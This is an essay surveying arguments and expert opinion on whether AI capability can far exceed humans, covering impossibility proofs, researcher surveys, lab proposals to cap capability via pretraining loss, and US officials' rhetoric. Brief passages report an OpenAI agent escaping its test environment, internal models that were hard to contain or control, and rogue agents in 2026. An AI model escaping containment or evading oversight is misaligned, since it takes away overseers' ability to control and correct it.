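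Kaplan accepts that AI systems could improve themselves but argues that nearly every process reaches a point where it can't be improved further. He imagines a programmer who cuts the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second. The programmer can never make the page arrive before the user asks for it. But the same improvements raise the number of pages the browser fetches per second from 0.1 to 1 to 10, and that number can keep rising as the waiting time approaches zero. Whether the example has a limit depends on what one measures, and even the waiting time fell by 99 per cent before getting close to its limit.

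Kaplan told Lehmann (2026), in the October 2026 interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the idea that AI will rise up and wipe out humanity is "complete and absolute nonsense". His reason in the earlier essay was that computers have no goals of their own, so a superintelligent AI, if someone somehow built one, would just sit there waiting for instructions. His argument is about what such an AI would want, and he doesn't claim that its ability would be limited to near the human level.

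### Landgrebe and Smith: no model of a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that human-level AI is impossible. If they are right, AI also cannot become much more capable than humans.

*Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the simplest form of their case. Human intelligence is a complex system, like a rainforest or the climate, with a vast number of parts that affect one another. Mathematicians can't model such systems in general, so nobody can model human intelligence. A commenter on the essay gives a more exact version:

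1. A neural network works only if its training data is representative of the situations in which people will use it.
2. Human behaviour has no stable distribution, so no set of data can represent it.
3. Therefore nobody can produce general human intelligence by training a network on data.

A chess program easily meets the first condition because the rules never change. The condition is harder to meet in conversation, because people constantly say things nobody has said before.

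The essay objects that people often build things they can't model, such as the internet and the global economy. The commenter thinks this misses the point, since Landgrebe and Smith claim limits on emulating a complex system whether or not anyone understands it. But the commenter also wonders whether exact emulation is necessary, since an aeroplane doesn't emulate a bird and a machine could outperform people at research without behaving like a person.

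The first premise also seems too strong, since it would rule out human learning. Children learn from a small, unrepresentative sample of the world and later cope with situations that nobody in their childhood had met, so representative data can't be essential for every learner. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that brains learn in some other way that no machine could use, and the difficulty of modelling brains doesn't show this.

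In the interview that the essay summarises, they also say that AI can only reproduce what it has seen and can't create new knowledge. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against this.

### Van Rooij and colleagues: learning as an intractable problem

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and five colleagues offered a mathematical proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program of limited size that behaves acceptably slightly more often than chance:

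probability of acceptable behaviour ≥ chance + ε

Here ε is a small margin. The theorem is that no method can solve this problem in a feasible amount of time unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-hard problems quickly, which nearly all computer scientists doubt.

The proof uses an earlier result about a different puzzle, which is to decide whether a short program fits all of a given set of data or whether no short program does noticeably better than guessing. That puzzle is NP-hard. If the engineer had a fast method for her own problem, she could apply it to the puzzle's data and test the resulting program on new examples. If the program beat chance, some short program must fit the data; otherwise none does. Her fast method would therefore solve an NP-hard puzzle, so it probably doesn't exist.

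In a reply the same year, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argued that van Rooij and colleagues do not justify treating the data in the puzzle as if it were human behaviour. Their theorem applies to a method that must work for every distribution of data the problem allows, including the hardest to learn, and actual human behaviour may be much easier.

A problem with a huge number of possible answers can be easy if it has the right structure. Suppose a light depends on some of 100 switches, and an engineer wants to know which. There are 2^100 possible sets, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. But if the engineer knows that the light is on exactly when an odd number of the relevant switches are on, about 110 random examples almost certainly give her enough equations to find the answer in around a million steps of arithmetic.

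Human behaviour has a lot of structure too, because people follow grammar, pursue goals and live in the same physical world. Guerzhoy adds that each learning method favours some patterns over others, so anyone attempting a proof would have to consider whether those patterns match human behaviour. The proof would also need a precise definition of "human-like".

Existing AI is further evidence that human data is not the worst case. The theorem's standard for success is only slightly better than chance, and language models give acceptable replies far more often than random choice would. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that conversation is only part of human behaviour, but they would then need a separate reason to think the rest is hard to learn.

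They accept that thinking may be a kind of computation, but argue that engineers can't feasibly reproduce it by training machines on data. This is a much stronger claim about methods than LeCun's, because it would apply to every learning method. But it concerns machines that learn to behave as people do, so it doesn't rule out a machine that surpasses people by practising against itself, as the best Go programs did.

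### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of Kurt Gödel proves that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer can apply. For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent, it can't prove G, and so G is true.

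Lucas and Penrose use Gödel's theorem to argue that the mind is not a computer. If a mathematician's mind were a computer, some formal system F would produce everything the mathematician could prove. F can't prove its Gödel sentence, G, but the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. So, they conclude, the mathematician can do something that F can't.

The main reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1960 to an earlier version, is that the mathematician can't see this. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove this as well:

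F proves Con(F) → G, but F does not prove Con(F)

To reach G, the mathematician would have to know that Con(F), the statement that F is consistent, is true. Here F describes everything that a human mind could prove, and experts can be wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it just as the second volume was going to press.

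Even if the argument worked, it would show very little about ability. Engineers could give a second machine the extra axiom Con(F), and it would then prove G. People would have an advantage over each machine on certain sentences about that machine, but this wouldn't help them cure a disease or design a chip faster than the machine could. Penrose also thinks the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate. He has allowed that a device built to use the same processes might think, so his proposed limit applies to computers, not to every possible machine.

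A reader commenting on Newport's September essay cited Lucas and Penrose to argue that superintelligent machines "are not possible, by any definition". The argument is directed against infallible machines, because the reader defined superintelligent machines as ones that never make mistakes and exceed people in every area, including deciding the truth of all logical statements. The reader accepts that machines could make fewer mistakes than people in most or all domains and outperform them in most economically valuable work. The reader calls this artificial general intelligence, but a machine that outperformed people this way by a wide margin would be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

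### How researchers regard these arguments

AI researchers give little weight to the impossibility arguments. The field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, rejects the argument from Gödel's theorem. The theorem by van Rooij and colleagues is more recent, and one of its authors specializes in computational complexity, but it appeared in a cognitive science journal, and the dispute over its assumption about data remains open. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum says its author had some trouble finding academic arguments that AI will never surpass human intelligence before coming across Landgrebe and Smith's book.

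The best-known sceptics don't rely on these arguments either. Many researchers share their doubt that current methods will be enough, but LeCun and Marcus want to replace or extend those methods because they think better ones exist. Landgrebe and Smith do believe that AI cannot be much more capable than humans, at least if it runs on computers. Landgrebe is the only person discussed here who both works in the AI industry and denies that anyone will ever build a machine with general human intelligence. His company developed software to manage things such as insurance claims and medical bills, so his view is evidence that the belief exists in the industry, but not that it is common in frontier laboratories.

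## What AI researchers and laboratory leaders say about a limit

Landgrebe is one company founder, whose view is weak evidence of what the rest of the field believes. Surveys cover many more AI researchers, and the heads of the frontier laboratories have said publicly how far they expect AI to go. Both kinds of evidence need careful reading, because researchers have mostly answered questions about dates and laboratory leaders earn money from AI.

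### Two early surveys

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the first surveys on superintelligence in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They asked people to suppose that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and then to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within 30. The median estimates were 10 per cent for two years and 75 per cent for 30. This wording comes close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence because it compares machines with the best humans.

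The sample was less satisfactory. Walsh (2017) points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, which few people would attend if they thought such intelligence was impossible.

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, sent 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when it would arrive. Eighty of them (41 per cent) replied.

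| Answer | Share of the 80 Fellows |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

This question is the closest in any of these surveys to one about a ceiling, and 20 Fellows answered "never". Their answers don't show why. They may have believed that no machine can be much more capable than the best humans, that nobody will ever work out how to build one, or that governments will forbid it. The 25 per cent is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of respondents who believed in a ceiling in 2016. The other three-quarters expected superintelligence eventually.

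### The AI Impacts surveys

Researchers at AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, put a similar question to much larger groups of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, which had 352 respondents, 21 per cent of those contacted. The second round had 738 respondents (17 per cent). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, which took place in October 2023 and had 2,778 respondents (15 per cent).

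The surveys define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each survey asked a random subset of respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and say how likely it was that there would then be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the question's exact wording.

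| Year of survey | People who answered | Median chance within 2 years of HLMI | Median chance within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 214 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 371 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | about 282 | 10% | 60% |

It is tempting to conclude that the median researcher gives a 40 per cent chance to a ceiling. But that 40 per cent also covers every future in which machines become vastly better after more than 30 years. Suppose someone thinks the breakthrough has the same chance of happening in each year after HLMI. If λ is the yearly rate, the chance that it happens within t years is

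1 − e^(−λt)

A chance of 60 per cent within 30 years gives λ ≈ 0.031. The same person would put the chance at about 6 per cent within two years and 95 per cent within a century. Someone who is certain there is no ceiling could therefore give answers very close to the medians.

The question can also miss belief in a ceiling, because AI Impacts explained "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A respondent who thought machines would never be more capable than the best humans, but would soon cost a thousandth as much to employ, could reasonably answer 100 per cent.

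Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thinks the 10 per cent figure makes no sense. He argues that if a machine designed completely differently from the brain can do everything better than people, it is very unlikely to be only slightly better. He has a point, because HLMI arrives only when machines master the last task that people still do better, and by then they would probably be far ahead at most others. But the question is about *all* professions, and machines could be far ahead in nearly every one and only just ahead in the last one they mastered. Some delay is therefore possible, though it is harder to see why it would usually be longer than two years.

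Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In 2022 AI Impacts asked how likely it was that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. A fifth of respondents put the chance at 20 per cent or less, and a third put it above 60 per cent. Opinion was just as divided in the 2016 survey.

Small changes in wording had large effects. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do all tasks by 2047. The date with the same chance for all occupations was 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such effects make the forecasts unreliable.

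Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but AI proved the Riemann hypothesis after three years. The survey answers are best treated as a record of what researchers believed before AI could do such things. Researchers who were surprised by this progress may now give machines a higher chance of surpassing people.

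A few respondents answered "never" or "infinity" when asked how many years some milestone would take. Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100 million years to include them in the calculations. But the questions were about when machines would match or beat people at particular tasks or at all tasks, so the answers don't show what anyone thought about machines becoming far more capable than people.

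### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, AAAI (2025) published a report by its presidential panel on the future of AI research. The panel had surveyed 475 people, of whom 67 per cent worked in universities and 19 per cent in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

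The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports the result as being about language models, but the question covered all current approaches. Either way, the result is an example of the no-method claim. More than 60 per cent of respondents also thought that human-like reasoning would require a large contribution from symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules. People who recommend a different method presumably think that some method could work. The question also covered only AGI, so a respondent could have doubted that scaling would produce it and still thought that another approach would lead to superintelligence.

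The Forecasting Research Institute has followed expert opinion through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in June 2025. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, who answer new questions about once a month. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), participants spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so they seem to have taken the questions seriously.

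The experts' forecasts were much more cautious than laboratory leaders' predictions. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts them with Mark Zuckerberg's claim that superintelligence is "in sight". The headline describes a disagreement about timing, and an expert can think Zuckerberg is much too optimistic about the date without doubting that superintelligence is possible.

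The Institute asked its panel what percentage of them would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched what had happened. In this scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The average answer, 23 per cent, is one of the panel's best-known results. The Institute first reported it as the chance that the average expert gave the scenario. But someone who was sure that progress would be slow, and expected 23 per cent of the panel to judge it differently, would also have answered 23. The Institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

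Later rounds of the panel covered AI research, the arrival of AGI and the danger of catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers the fourth round, on how AI would affect AI research and the leading technology companies. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth round, in which the panel forecast when AGI would arrive and what might help or block it. An obstacle could delay AGI for decades without limiting how capable machines eventually become.

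None of these surveys directly measures belief in a limit on AI capability. A better question would be whether any machine could ever be much more capable than the best humans in practically every field, regardless of when, how or at what price. The existing surveys show only that most respondents in 2016 expected superintelligence eventually, and that the median respondent in 2022 and 2023 thought vastly better machines would probably follow within 30 years of HLMI.

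### Shane Legg and Geoffrey Hinton

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, which rejects the idea that AI will plateau at the human level. He gave his reasons more informally in a December 2025 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast. When asked whether human intelligence was the upper limit of what is possible, he said it absolutely was not.

Legg compared the brain with a data centre. The brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, uses 20 watts, and sends signals about 100 times a second in each channel, at about 30 metres per second. A data centre can weigh thousands of tonnes, use 200 megawatts, and send signals billions of times a second, at up to the speed of light. Each of these figures is at least a million times the brain's.

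This comparison shows that machines can have vastly more resources than brains, but not how well machines use them. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, but elephants can't do physics. Legg would also need to assume that engineers can find designs that turn extra resources into extra ability. Over the past decade, developers have repeatedly made models more capable by giving them more computing power, which supports that assumption.

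In 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and more than 20 others published *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* in *Science*. They wrote that there is no fundamental reason for AI progress to slow or halt at the human level. They pointed out that AI had already surpassed people at predicting how proteins fold, and that engineers can run millions of copies of a system.

Hinton's own argument is mainly that neural networks can share knowledge much faster than people can. He estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information. Identical copies of a neural network can share what they learn by averaging the changes to their connections. If a network has a trillion connections and each takes 16 bits to describe, one exchange transfers 16 trillion bits. A person speaking a sentence every five seconds would need about 25,000 years to convey that much.

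The calculation exaggerates the advantage, because most of those bits carry little new knowledge and a good sentence can convey a lot. But even a much smaller advantage would let a thousand copies each study a different subject and all learn the results, which no group of people can do. The argument most directly supports Bostrom's idea of collective superintelligence, and is less relevant to whether a single copy could have ideas that no person could have.

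### A limit that people would have to impose

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should keep building smarter AI but "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Under their proposal, the limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

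Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes large gaps in the plan. Altman and Brockman don't specify the first limit, except that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They also don't say who would check that laboratories comply, or what would happen to one that didn't.

The proposal for an agreement on how far AI may exceed people makes little sense if AI can't exceed them by much. Someone who was merely unsure whether a ceiling lies near the human level might still want the agreement as a precaution. But Altman and Brockman write of looking ahead to superintelligence, and in another policy document OpenAI discusses AI "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". That contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that people who use AI will keep up with it.

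Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had already written in 2023 that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, according to a linkpost on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Measuring how far a model has come

To enforce such a limit, laboratories would need a way to measure capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's current chief scientist, had suggested perplexity a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it to be a useful assistant. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N places in a text, its loss is

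L = −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. Lower is better.

Perplexity cannot fall below a certain level, because no model can predict every choice a writer makes. Nobody knows what that level is for ordinary text or code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself lists this "unknown floor" among the difficulties.

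The floor doesn't mark the human level. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even a small version of GPT-3 was better than people at guessing the next word of ordinary web text, though it was far worse than people at most other tasks. So a model's perplexity doesn't measure how far it is ahead of people in general, and laboratories would need other tests to set a limit "relative to people".

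OpenAI's figures show that its models were still some way from the floor. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the loss of 13 OpenAI models on part of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. A loss nearing its floor would normally fall more and more slowly. But these results come from one company's code, and a faster fall doesn't show where the floor is.

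Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work with other laboratories on shared measures. Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss alone would push laboratories to do more of that training instead. Larsen and colleagues add that laboratories could game the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter "Z" would predict ordinary text worse, and so stay under the limit, but could still be extremely capable.

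Kaplan and Pachocki disagreed about how to measure progress, but neither suggested that it would soon stop without a limit. Kaplan says he wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Someone confident that self-improvement would end near the human level would have much less reason to worry about it.

Employees have expressed similar fears. On 24 November, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The report is evidence that employees expect AI to become more dangerous, but it is weaker evidence about whether they see a limit to its capabilities, because a model can be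 hard to control without being more capable than the best humans.

### Looking for dissent inside the laboratories

Searches of laboratory publications, interviews with staff and news coverage up to early December 2026 found no current employee of a frontier laboratory who argues that AI cannot be much more capable than humans. These sources leave out private conversations, and thousands of employees have never written about the subject. The best-known dissenters did not make this argument either. Chollet, who was at Google when he wrote his 2017 essay, expected civilisation to create superhuman AI eventually, and LeCun's disagreement at Meta was about methods.

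Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, sounds more like someone who believes in a limit, but his claim was about current methods and timing. On the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026, he dismissed the idea of a "God AI" that would understand human language, genomes, proteins and physics supremely well. He said no researcher had any reasonable ability to create it, but allowed that it might exist someday, on a timescale he called biblical or galactic. The term also implies near-omniscience, so Huang could be right about "God AI" even if machines much more capable than the best humans arrived soon.

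Huang's motives differ from the laboratory leaders'. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI, and fear of superintelligence could lead governments to restrict those sales. On the same podcast, he complained that predictions of doom were harming the industry.

Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize after working at Epoch AI, expects a long wait but does not believe in a limit. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the full automation of work was 2040. Many people at the laboratories would consider both estimates very cautious.

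Erdil gives a 20 per cent chance that AI will be better than every expert within about two years, so he can't be sure that such AI is impossible. The other 80 per cent includes the possibility that it arrives later. Erdil has long argued that AI needs more computing power, data and experience of the real world before it can replace people everywhere. These are reasons for delay, and a delay of 14 years is much shorter than Huang's galactic timescale.

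### The commercial motive

Laboratories have good commercial reasons to predict superintelligence. The prospect attracts investors and staff, and it makes today's products look like early versions of something much greater. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*, which suspected that the grandest claims were made "with at least one eye on marketing". Warnings that a product is dangerously powerful can serve the same purpose, because they also advertise its power.

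How much a statement reveals therefore depends on how likely its author would be to make it without believing it. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a chief executive privately expects superintelligence or privately doubts it. If believers would predict it in public 90 per cent of the time and doubters 60 per cent, hearing the prediction raises the probability of belief only from 50 to 60 per cent:

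0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

If only 10 per cent of doubters would say it, the probability rises to 90 per cent. Statements are more informative when the speaker has less to gain, or made them before having anything to sell.

Several prominent figures wrote or spoke about advanced AI when they were not working for an AI company. Legg called his doctoral thesis *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Hinton gave up his job at Google, and warned in his 2024 Nobel banquet speech that companies seeking short-term profits would not put safety first. Most of the academics who answered the surveys had no product to sell, though many depended on grants for AI research.

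AI companies have also made some expensive decisions recently. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment. On the day of Altman and Brockman's proposal, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei also announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Landymore is unimpressed, and remarks that Altman is better placed than almost anyone to slow AI down.

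These delays are fairly short, and shared limits could also help the leading laboratories by stopping rivals from overtaking them. Altman and Brockman say openly that cautious companies need common rules to avoid falling behind. But a company that privately expected AI to stop near the human level could calm governments and customers more easily by saying so. It could still earn enormous sums from AI that was no better than skilled people but much cheaper.

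The commercial motive is a good reason to discount the dates laboratory leaders give for superintelligence, because investors care whether it is three years away or 30. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the leaders think superintelligence is possible. It could also explain some of the lack of public dissent. An engineer who believed in a ceiling would gain little by contradicting an employer whose value depends on AI not having one, so this silence is weaker evidence of what ordinary employees believe than of what their leaders believe.

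## What officials in government have said about superintelligence

Government officials have reasons to play superintelligence up or down even though they don't sell AI, because they want economic growth, votes and an advantage over rival countries. When they talk about AI, they mostly discuss jobs, security and competition, and seldom how capable machines could become. In the United States, a White House adviser dismissed fears of superintelligence in 2025, and a year later the president ordered his government to call all AI "super intelligence".

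### David Sacks on the "Doomer narratives"

In August 2025, David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Sacks, doomers had expected one leading model to improve itself rapidly, become a godlike superintelligence and leave every competitor behind. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, lists four reasons Sacks gave for thinking this had not happened.

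| Sacks's reason | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The leading models score about the same on benchmarks, and companies keep overtaking one another | The pace of progress |
| Open-source models offer 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost | Who can use AI |
| Many specialised applications, rather than one superintelligence, will probably capture the value | Who profits from AI |
| People must give models context, prompt them heavily and check their output | What models could do alone in 2025 |

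The first reason is a fairly good argument for the no-explosion claim. If a rival always matches the leading laboratory three months later, and ability doubles every year, the leader stays about 19 per cent ahead. If ability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable as the rival. Close scores are therefore some evidence that progress was not explosive in 2025. But two laboratories can stay 19 per cent apart while both go far beyond the best humans, so we can't tell from the scores where progress will end.

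Benchmark scores can also hide one model's lead over others. No model can score above 100 per cent, so models with very different abilities can get similar high scores on an easy test. Public scores leave out any stronger models that laboratories have not released. Sacks was also early in declaring the predictions wrong. *AI 2027*, the best-known story of a rapid takeoff, came out only four months before his post and placed the takeoff in 2027.

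The figures on open-source models imply that these models give four to nine times as much capability per dollar as the leading models, and that the last tenth or fifth of capability accounts for most of a leading model's price. This looks like diminishing returns on spending. But the figures describe what customers paid in 2025, and a year later the same ratio could hold between two models that were both much more capable.

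Only the fourth reason concerns what AI can do. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes the post at length, including the remark that models are "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. This remark concerns independence, and a machine can be far better than people at a task it didn't choose, as chess programs are. The rogue agents of summer 2026 also give reason to doubt that models still depend on people for every goal.

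Checking a model's output is often much quicker than producing it, so the need for people to check it need not hold AI to a human level. An expert who needs an hour to check work that would have taken them 100 hours to produce can do about 100 times as much with the model as alone. Computers can also do some of the checking, as they did for several of the mathematical proofs of 2026.

Sacks came closest to dismissing advanced AI when he called predictions of mass unemployment "as overhyped as AGI itself". But people can overhype something that is possible, and he praised AI's "wondrous progress" in the same post. He also wrote that the race was highly dynamic and that the situation could change. If he had believed that no machine could far surpass people, he could simply have told the doomers so, without that caveat.

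Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, made a similar argument that month, after OpenAI released GPT-5. He wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively disproved. He was disputing how soon AGI would arrive. A single disappointing release could be evidence against AGI arriving soon, but it could hardly show how capable machines will eventually become.

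By January 2026, Sacks was mainly worried about public opinion. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that a "fit of pessimism" could lead to too much regulation and cause the United States to lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). He objected to the prospect of 1,200 different state laws and cited a survey in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI would do more good than harm. He has since left the post. His remarks at Davos did not suggest a limit on AI's capabilities. His talk of a race doesn't show that he expected superintelligence either, since governments also compete over technologies such as fighter jets and mobile networks.

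### From "artificial" to "super"

In September 2026 the administration began using the language that Sacks had mocked. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that US government documents would now call AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*). He said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", and he rejected global control of it. Less than a week earlier, Geoffrey Hinton had told senators that Congress had about a year to act.

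Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence" as a new name for AI. "Super intelligence" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September, Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs agencies to use the new name in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Existing contracts, grants and regulations keep the old name. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the order cites no consultation other than the poll.

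The order defines super intelligence using the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law, which does not depend on how capable a system is. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, gives this definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. An email spam filter meets the definition, and so does a website that recommends films. Read literally, the definition might exclude a machine that set its own objectives, which is the kind of superintelligence people fear most.

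Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November to propose a new legal definition to Congress. A definition based on ability would be much better evidence of the administration's beliefs than the name is, especially if it required a machine to outperform the best humans.

The order explains why its drafters think the old name is out of date. Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* quotes a passage saying that today's most advanced systems do more than imitate parts of human intelligence and "increasingly amplify human ingenuity". The passage describes people achieving more because they have better tools, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI. It leaves open whether a machine could far surpass people on its own.

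The change also had a simpler reason, which is that many Americans dislike AI. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the new label as part of an effort to improve AI's image. Stanciuc reports that Trump posted a page of the order online with the signatures of six technology leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who in January had put the arrival of a "God AI" on a biblical or galactic timescale. Since Huang signed a document about the "era of super intelligence" nine months later, people can evidently endorse the phrase without expecting a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

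On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who still said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" Scribner (2026), in the Axios report *Trump*, points out that the White House's AI website was still using the term that day. The order sets no penalty for using the old name, but the State Department had already told diplomats to use the new one, and a government chatbot corrected an Axios reporter who asked it about AI.

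Diplomats must say "super intelligence" whatever they think, so their use of the term is not evidence of what they believe. The renaming has also made officials' beliefs harder to study. A federal report that mentioned superintelligence before September 2026 was probably about machines more capable than people, but a later one may be about software for processing tax forms. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, warns companies of a related problem: federal documents and their own contracts may use different names for what is often, but not always, the same technology.

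### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to make sure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group will consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

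Choosing an intelligence chief and a treasury secretary would make sense whether a government expects superintelligence or only better weapons and higher productivity. The stated aim of staying ahead of other countries would also make sense either way, because a country can lead the world in a technology whether or not that technology has a limit.

Vance's other statements are more informative. In a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he said he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He was much more relaxed about jobs, and pointed out that cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work. His willingness to discuss AI escaping human control is only weak evidence against his believing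 that AI can't be much more capable than humans, because a machine could be hard to control without being much more capable than people.

### Dean Ball and the railway

Dean Ball is a former White House adviser who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. When asked whether a superpersuasive AI could get California's high-speed railway built, he answered with a flat "No". He expects AI to advance a great deal, so his answer shows that a person can believe greater intelligence would bring low returns on one project without believing in a limit to AI's abilities.

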